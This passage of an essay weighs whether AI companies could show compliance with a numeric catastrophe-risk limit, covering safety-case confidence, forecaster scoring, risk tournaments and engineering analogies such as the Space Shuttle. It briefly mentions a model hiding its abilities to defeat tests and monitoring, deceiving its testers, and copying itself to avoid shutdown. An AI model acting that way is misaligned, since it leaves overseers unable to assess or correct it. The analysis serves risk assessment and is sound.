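This is Ord and colleagues' formula with the unknown risk set to its highest possible value. For Sizewell B, treating the 1 in 1,000 figure as certain would have required 99.91% confidence that the risk was at most 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a company claims that its yearly risk of catastrophe is at most 1 in 20,000, half the limit. Doubt about the claim can then add no more than the other half, so x can be at most about 1 in 20,000, which requires 99.995% confidence in the claim. With 99% confidence, the worst-case risk is about 1%, or 100 times the limit. Claiming a lower risk hardly helps, because even a claim of zero risk would need 99.99% confidence.

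Confidence that high is probably unattainable. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system cannot do serious harm through hacking, which had seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, and they expected even that to be very hard where a component involved judgements about the future. By the same arithmetic, 99.995% confidence overall would require about 99.9993% in each.

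Bishop and colleagues call their bound too conservative to be useful when it rests on opinion alone. It quickly becomes less conservative once a system has run without failing, because that rules out the possibility that the system always fails. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that software fails at most 5 times in 10,000 uses. The bound on its failure probability starts at about 1% and falls below 6 in 10,000 after 50 uses without a failure.

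If each year counts as one use, the same method helps an AI company that is 99% confident in its claim of 1 in 20,000. Ten years without a catastrophe would cut the worst-case annual risk from 1% to about 4 in 10,000, and 74 years would bring it down to the limit. But this assumes every year is equally dangerous, and much of the doubt concerns models not yet released.

The conclusion also depends on which beliefs the expert is willing to state. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a general version of the method, which considers every starting opinion that fits the evidence and reports the worst result. As the expert commits to more detailed beliefs, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. A regulator would therefore have to decide which beliefs a company may assume and which it must justify.

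Some companies may want to claim that their AI cannot cause the catastrophe at all. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows that if software has a 99% chance of being free of dangerous faults, its chance of ever failing dangerously is at most 1%, however long it runs. The risk allowed by the AI limit also adds up to about 1% over a century, so 99% confidence that a model is incapable of catastrophe could be enough to meet the limit on average over that time. However, the whole 1% risk might fall in the first year, and the claim would no longer apply once the company released a more capable model.

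Bertolino and Strigini also recommend realistic tests to find out how bad the unlucky case would be. The first Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test can reveal a fault like that.

### What a second argument adds

A company that can't make one safety argument reliable enough can add another. Ord and colleagues praise an analysis of LHC black holes for doing this. Its first argument was that tiny black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they should at least keep their electric charge, so the Earth would long ago have trapped the ones made by cosmic rays without being destroyed. If they lost their charge too, the survival of dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

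Suppose an AI company has two safety arguments, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the yearly risk of catastrophe is 5% when both are wrong and 1 in a million otherwise, the total yearly risk is about 6 in a million, well within the limit.

Errors are rarely that independent. Kent pointed out that the bounds on collider risk drawn from natural evidence relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both kinds of argument. Similarly, a model that hides its abilities could defeat both tests of its abilities and monitoring of its behavior.

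But the second argument can be enough even if it is far from independent of the first. In the example, the company meets the limit if both arguments are wrong no more than about 0.2% of the time, so the second has to hold in only four out of five of the cases where the first is wrong. An auditor should ask how likely the second argument is to hold if the first is wrong, and why. For instance, strict controls on who can obtain dangerous pathogens would still work if a model had deceived its testers.

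Having a second team redo the work will catch calculation errors but not a false belief that both teams share. To reduce unconscious bias, Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work. Kent had already taken the contrarian side in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, arguing that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the world is at stake.

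New evidence can also test a safety argument after a project has begun. Ellis and colleagues noted that a thousand of the LHC's collisions between heavy nuclei would be enough for a first check of the model behind their strangelet argument. Billions were planned, so the check would come while most of any risk still lay ahead. An AI company could use a limited release in the same way if it stated beforehand which results would show that its safety argument was wrong.

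## Testing the forecasters who supply the number

An auditor who puts a 1% chance on a company's safety argument being unsound has made a forecast, and someone has to decide whether to trust it. Defenders of numeric limits argue that a good record on hundreds of questions whose outcomes later became known is a reason to trust a forecaster on a question whose outcome may never be known. This defence requires a way to grade forecasts and some reason to think that people who forecast elections or interest rates well can also estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe.

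### How to grade a forecast

If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them should happen. Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasts that depart from the average when there is good reason to.

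The two most common scoring rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

In 2022, researchers asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records on short-range geopolitical questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

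| | Forecast of 2.3% | Forecast of 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty now that it has happened | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Brier penalty if it had not | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Log penalty now that it has happened | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Log penalty if it had not | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. One question is weak evidence about either group, because the superforecasters would have done slightly better than the other group if AI had failed.

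Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 8.6% and reports it expects a Brier penalty of 0.0786. Reporting 2.3% instead raises that to 0.0826. In general, if the right probability is p and the forecaster reports r, the average extra cost is

Brier: (r − p)²

Log: p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

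The Brier and log scoring rules differ most at very small probabilities. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the forecaster says 1%, the average extra penalty per question is about 0.0001 under the Brier score and about 0.0095 under the log score. If the forecaster says zero and the event happens, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite.

### Whether precise numbers and tested experts do better

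There is good evidence that precise probabilities carry information on ordinary questions. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to coarser scales, including the verbal expressions that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. The rounded forecasts scored consistently worse. A company that reports a risk as "low" or "very unlikely" is rounding in the same way. But few geopolitical questions have odds near 1 in 10,000, so although the study supports saying "5%" instead of "unlikely", it has little bearing on whether anyone can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

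Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method for weighting experts' judgments. Each expert first answers "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers only the analyst knows, by giving a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analyst calculates how likely misses at least as bad as the expert's would be if the expert were calibrated, and multiplies that by a measure of how narrow the ranges were. The result is the expert's weight, and anyone below a cut-off gets none.

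A calibrated expert should miss about one of ten seed questions. An expert who misses six gets almost no weight, because a calibrated one would miss that many only about once in 7,000 such tests.

Testing forecasters on seed questions would suit the hacking models for which Murray and colleagues asked experts for best guesses and ranges, since last year's breaches could supply the questions. Such a test is useful because it screens out experts whose ranges are too narrow. But ten questions about 90% ranges cannot show whether an expert's estimate of 1 in 10,000 should have been 1 in 1,000.

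### What a record can show at 1 in 10,000

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think no track record could show whether a forecaster is accurate about very unlikely events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they regard forecasts of AI existential risk as guesses in any case, and they support the point about track records with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. For F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

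Their footnote gives the reasoning. G's floor is ε, here 0.01, and F and G differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below it. On those questions F's average advantage is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all questions it is of order ε² and ε³ respectively. A single question's score has a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard error of about √(0.1/N). For that error to be much smaller than F's advantage, N must be of order 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

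The arithmetic is sound for that set-up. If anything, the figures are too low, since keeping the dropped constants gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion. But F and G answer different questions, so most of the random variation in the comparison comes from one of them happening to draw easier ones. Anyone who wanted to compare two forecasters would give them the same questions.

The smaller figures in the next table come from redoing Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, to the same 95% standard, with both forecasters answering the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor did not calculate these figures themselves.

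| Set-up | Questions needed, log score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same questions for both | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with a true probability under 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

On the same questions, F and G get identical scores 99% of the time and luck cancels out. Under the log score, F's average advantage per question is then about ε²/4 and the variance of that advantage is also about ε²/4. The number of questions needed is therefore

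1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

where 1.645 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. Only 1% of those questions separate the two forecasters, so a tester who could pick out the rare events beforehand would need about a thousand.

G says 1% when the true probability is 1 in 10,000. Testing can detect a hundredfold error like this, so Narayanan and Kapoor's description of a habit of overstating tiny risks as "empirically undetectable" is too strong for errors this large. The AI limit requires much finer distinctions. If every question had a true probability of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 3,200 questions under the log score to expose a forecaster who always said 1 in 1,000.

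Checking a forecaster's calibration at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 resolved questions. By the rule of three, the record would rule out a frequency above 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, only if none of the 30,000 events happened. A forecaster whose figure was exactly right would expect three to happen, and three would be consistent with a true frequency anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.9 in 10,000. The events would also have to be independent, so 30,000 forecasts that different shares would fall in the same crash would count as roughly one. The largest tournament on catastrophic risk asked 172 questions.

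Thirty thousand questions is a lot, but they can resolve in parallel, whereas confirming the limit directly would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. The harder problem is that the questions would have to be about events other than AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings. Similarly, 30,000 good answers about rare floods and bankruptcies would show skill at predicting rare events that have past cases to count, but not necessarily unprecedented ones.

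Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score pushes forecasters towards higher estimates. If an event happens, the penalty is 4.6 for someone who said 1% and 13.8 for someone who said 1 in a million, so a forecaster who finds a wide range of probabilities plausible has reason to report the high end. They note that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean of that range, although "true belief" might correspond better to the median.

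A regulator checking a limit on probability, though, should use the mean. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the yearly risk is 1 in a million and gives a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million, well within the limit, but the mean, which is the total probability, is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first serious attempt to bring forecasters with track records to this question. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). They forecast alone and in teams over four stages, explained their probabilities to one another in writing, and were rewarded for sharing their best arguments.

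The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants also forecast the chance of the harm in the AI limit, the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, which had to occur within a five-year period. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians of this second forecast for three dates. The table compares them with two sets of forecasts from 2026 and shows the average yearly risk as a multiple of the 1 in 10,000 limit, assuming that each forecast runs to the end of the year named.

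| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% (0.1 times the limit) | 0.73% (3 times) | 2.13% (3 times) |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% (4 times) | 5% (18 times) | 12% (16 times) |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 0.3% (7 times) | 2% (8 times) | 5% (7 times) |
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% (11 times) | 6% (25 times) | 12.3% (18 times) |

The only figure within the limit is the 2022 superforecasters' forecast for the period up to 2030. All the others exceed the limit by a factor of 3 to 25. A company could cite that one figure to claim compliance, so the rule would have to specify the forecast period.

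The institute reported the tournament's first accuracy results in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the average participant in either group did no better than a formula that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

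The defence depends most on the more accurate participants favouring a particular view of the long-run danger, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. A regulator who picked the best-scoring forecasters would have got about the same spread of opinion as one who picked at random. This is weak evidence against the defence, since there were only 38 questions and many of them concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Still, a track record that does not distinguish between estimates of 0.38% and 3% gives no reason to believe either.

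Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, including the mathematics medal, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range questions, so they used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. The idea is that when nobody can know the truth yet, a forecaster's own careful answer is the best available prediction of what other careful people will say. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the method has done as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it works for AI extinction, because it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer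 to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Forecasters could now base those guesses on the tournament's published medians.

The best reciprocal scorers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, against 12% for all AI experts, though the top fifth was five people. Hadshar offers an explanation other than superior judgement for why superforecasters did well on this measure. They were better only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social circle and had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

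Neither group was a neutral sample. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader quoted the report's finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually seriously. Another noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months debating existential risk may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

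The form of the question can matter more than who answers it. The organisers also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% when the survey asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million. An employee of the institute expected the answers of experts and superforecasters to vary much less, but said the forecasting of low probabilities is "very little studied".

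### Why months of argument changed so little

After the tournament, some of the same researchers put people who disagreed in closer contact. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worrier 31. The worriers' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

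If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the worriers' 20% is about 29 times the limit and the sceptics' 0.12% is about a sixth of it. Both forecasts are for existential catastrophe, which is worse than the harm the limit covers, the deaths of a tenth of humanity. A sceptic's forecast for that lesser harm could therefore exceed the limit even if their forecast for existential catastrophe does not.

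The obvious explanations accounted for little of the gap. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed about when AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work, with the worriers giving an 88% chance that it would happen before 2100 and the sceptics 90%. But the sceptics expected everything after that to go slowly. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worriers. The two groups were close on the chance of some very bad outcome over the next thousand years, putting it at 30% and 40%.

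The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers should change minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, a question of that quality would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. By this measure, near-term evidence would close only about 5% of the gap for a regulator with a divided panel.

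That is discouraging for anyone who hopes experts will converge on a number before a limit takes effect. It is slightly less discouraging for the wider project, because the participants chose those questions in 2023 and some of their forecasts for 2030 will prove much more accurate than others.

### Forecasts that can fail sooner

A panel is easier to trust if it has also forecast lesser harms, and if it said beforehand how new developments would change its forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* meets the second condition. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

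The typical respondent thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but when the researchers ran the test, they found that models already had. The panel, whose headline risk estimate was 0.3%, was therefore out of date on a fact that anyone with the test could have checked. Its own conditional forecast showed that correcting the mistake could raise the estimate up to fivefold. The experts also said that safeguards on the models, together with compulsory screening of DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%. Regulators should want these conditional forecasts at least as much as the headline figure.

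The AI limit concerns the death of a tenth of humanity, which is 8,000 times the toll of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. In that survey, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic of the smaller size. The limit would hold for epidemics alone only if fewer than about 1 in 120 of the extra ones killed a tenth of humanity, and the survey did not cover how many would.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of AI catastrophe by the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel made them between May 19 and June 10, 2026, for different speeds of AI progress. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median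 expert put it at 1%. Per year, those chances are about 2 and 22 times the limit. The forecast risk therefore exceeds the limit even if progress is slow, but by how much depends heavily on how fast the experts expect AI to progress.

The same panel also made forecasts that can be checked against events. Experts expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The 2025 figure was nearly $21 billion. They also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. These imply about a 16% chance by 2031, so five years without such an event would be only weak evidence against the forecasters. The cybercrime forecasts are a better test because a new figure comes out every year.

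### Forecasts made by AI

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models. It takes the median of four leading models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Each week, each model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

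Its definition of catastrophe, the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population with AI as the immediate cause, is nearly the same as the limit's. On September 10 the models forecast a 0.01% chance of such a catastrophe within 12 months. That is exactly 1 in 10,000, and the limit requires the chance to stay below 1 in 10,000, so taken literally the forecast breaches it. But the published figure has only one significant digit, and anything between 0.005% and 0.015% would round to it. This is the first AI forecast that could be compared with the limit, and it is too close to 1 in 10,000 to show whether the limit is met.

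The longer forecast exceeds the limit much more clearly. A 0.47% chance by the end of 2030 averages about 0.11% a year, or 11 times the limit. If the first year carries only 0.01%, the remaining three-plus years average 14 times the limit. The models' forecasts evidently imply that the danger will grow fast, so a rule covering only the next 12 months would pass a company this year and then have to stop it soon afterwards.

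The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged widely, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The dashboard's 2050 figure was 6% at launch, but some weeks later Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gave it as under 5%. With shifts like this, a company at 1 in 12,000 one week could be over the limit the next without having done anything.

Estimates from four models are not independent evidence either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that newer models agree with one another more than older ones do. The spread in their answers fell from 5.5 percentage points to 3.4, while their average estimate has not risen.

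The reason to listen to these forecasters is their record. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment it uses to account for the time since then grows less reliable as that time increases.

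Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasized that warning much more. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but its complaints are specific. The superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The questions were also easier to look up than the ones clients ask. And forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

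For catastrophes, the most important complaint about model forecasters is that they copy existing forecasts. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked every ForecastBench entrant with enough resolved market questions as of August 11. Of those, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of entrants. Repeating a good price is useful where one exists, but there is no market price for the risk that a tenth of humanity dies. The nearest substitute is other people's published estimates, which the models have read.

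The general evidence for AI forecasters has strengthened since then. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Good Judgment had cited professional forecasters' large lead over AI systems in quarterly competitions on the forecasting site Metaculus, but one of Alexander's examples comes from another contest on the site, the Metaculus Cup. The top systems are usually specialised, and Alexander estimates that general models like those on AIRO are about six months behind them.

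Models that forecast well on traditional questions may not do as well on conditional ones, such as how much a safeguard would reduce the risk. About a year earlier, the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. The researchers Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

AI forecasters make it practical to test whether events given a probability of 1 in 10,000 happen about that often. A person could not answer enough questions for this test, but a model can answer 30,000 about rare events in an afternoon at little cost. Share prices, rainfall and shipping accidents would supply them. Nobody seems to have run this test. Passing it would show that a model can handle tiny probabilities where there is data. Failing would be more useful, because if a model is wrong by a factor of ten about rare storms, there is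 no reason to trust its estimate for an AI catastrophe.

AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms offer a more direct check. Harford points out that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual way to test a forecast, does not work when the forecast is of everyone's death. The dashboard also covers losses that survivors could measure, starting at a thousand deaths or the equivalent in money, and he thinks these might reveal something about the larger risks. Like precursors, they would test the early links in the chain.

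Forecasters have done worst at predicting the speed of AI progress, which all these estimates depend on. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have made the same mistake every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

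Forecasters have given too little weight to rapid AI progress. The expert panel's median risk estimate by 2030 was 0.3% overall and 1% if progress is rapid. If forecasters are still making this error, the overall figure is too low, and the rapid-progress forecast, at about 22 times the limit, deserves more attention than the overall forecast, at 7 times. The forecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal in mathematics also gave the only estimate in the table that met the limit, 0.01% by 2030.

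## Finding out how much of an estimate is judgement

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, or roughly 100 times the limit of 1 in 10,000. His estimate covers only extinction, so the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity would be at least as high. He gave no calculation in the post, and critics replied that he had none. If they are right about all such estimates, checking one against a numeric limit means comparing somebody's opinion with a precise number.

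### Where the numbers come from

Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the argument behind these replies in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they look for anything that could oblige a sceptic to accept an estimate. Car insurers can base estimates on past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

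An estimate can also come from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. For AI, the corresponding unknowns are technical progress and government policy, and no such theory exists for either. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this leaves only the forecaster's judgement, and that calling it a subjective probability merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it.

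They object to using these numbers in public policy, where a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons. They put the burden of proof on people with high estimates because those people are asking for restrictions. Under a numeric limit, though, a company would use a low estimate to get permission, and by the same principle it would owe the public an explanation. One reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it.

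Hubinger's critics mostly repeated the charge more bluntly. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that the median of many baseless numbers is still baseless. Wright's *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (2026) notes that Hubinger had earlier put existential risk from AI at about 80%. That earlier figure had no ten-year deadline, and an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, so the two figures are less inconsistent than they look.

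Computer engineer Bryan Cantrill argues in The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026) that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability of catastrophe needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 to reach 10%, and someone who starts at 10% needs equally strong evidence in the other direction to reach 1 in 10,000. Which claim is extraordinary therefore depends on the starting probability, which is what the two sides disagree about.

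Other critics were more concerned with what the public hears. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) accepts that probabilities help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but says that a public "10%" from a senior researcher implies expertise and evidence that do not exist. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) gives the example of a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits guessing. The client would be angry even if the adviser sincerely believed the figure.

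According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

The critics are right that Hubinger's figure is a judgement, but that doesn't make it worthless or make every estimate equally arbitrary. Engineers have estimated the chances of rare disasters for half a century. We can see how much judgement went into their numbers by having separate teams estimate the same risk and by comparing old estimates with what happened later.

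### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. They received the same documents, visited the site together, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on common assumptions. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that their estimates of how often the same accidents would happen, and how much harm they would cause, still differed widely.

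*ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) reports that a similar exercise with 11 teams, held from 1988 to 1990, had also produced very large differences. The organisers of that exercise could not trace the causes in enough detail, so the later project split the calculations into small pieces and compared them one by one. The teams differed in their assumptions, choice of failure data and physical models. Lauridsen and colleagues add that analysts have often obtained significantly different results from the same computer program.

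The organisers also changed the setting in a way that would have reduced the disagreement. They invented the plant's surroundings to keep it anonymous, and made the population denser than it really was. Most people near the real site faced very low doses of gas, where the uncertainties are much greater, and those low values could have widened the spread of estimates. An AI limit of 1 in 10,000 a year concerns similarly low risks.

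In an older European exercise on the reliability of reactor systems, each team stated a range of error around its own answer. Lauridsen and colleagues report that these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams, so the teams had underestimated their uncertainty. If a company reports that its yearly risk is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20,000, that range reflects only how much its own team's answers vary, and a second team's answer might fall well outside it.

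The ammonia plant teams that worked with probabilities ranked the accidents in much the same order, even though their frequency estimates were far apart. Teams that considered only the consequences of an accident could produce a completely different order. Weinberg explains in *Science and Its Limits* why comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures. If two reactors are identical except that one has a spare set of emergency pumps, the ratio of their risks depends only on how often those pumps fail, and errors in the rest of the analysis cancel out.

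An AI developer could therefore have good reason to say that a new safeguard halves a risk, or that a new model is more dangerous than the last one, without knowing whether either model is within the limit. Checking that requires an estimate of the absolute risk, which is what the teams disagreed about most.

As an invented example, suppose five teams assess the same AI company and estimate its yearly risk at 1 in 200,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 12,000, 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 900. Three of the five estimates, including the median, are within the limit, but the average is about 1 in 3,400, nearly three times the limit. A company that hired one team at random would probably pass, and it could make sure of passing by hiring all five and publishing only the lowest estimate.

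### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew often enough for its record to settle an argument about its risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven in January 1986. In an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates inside NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers.

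Feynman later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would keep a flight from finishing. Two engineers' answers were equivalent to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that the risk could not be quantified and that NASA relied on past experience, quality control and engineering judgement. When Feynman pressed him for a number, he gave 1 in 100,000.

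All four answers were judgements, but some judgements at NASA were based on more evidence. An official responsible for launch safety had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early failures of new designs suggested a rate of 1 in 50 for a mature rocket, and special care with parts and inspection might bring that below 1 in 100. Others at NASA replied that the shuttle carried people, so it was different. The safety official also used judgement in deciding how much to lower the rate for maturity and care, but started from a count that anyone could check.

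The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles, Challenger and Columbia. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39%. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, it is about 1 in 1.1 million. A record of exactly two losses is about 260,000 times more probable under the engineers' figure than under the managers'.

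Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the shuttle they were then flying. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of past flights using what the agency had learned since. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and dropped substantially only after NASA had found out from the two accidents what was wrong.

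That recalculation is also a model, and the record fits it only moderately well. If the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 successful flights before Challenger would have been 8%. Still, 24 successes could exclude only risks above about 12%, so NASA could not have ruled out 1 in 10 by counting them. It had better evidence from returning boosters, on which engineers had already seen that hot gas had eroded the type of seal that later failed on Challenger.

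### Reactors and the accidents that did not count

Nuclear regulators have relied on calculated probabilities since the 1970s. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, question the authority of these calculations.

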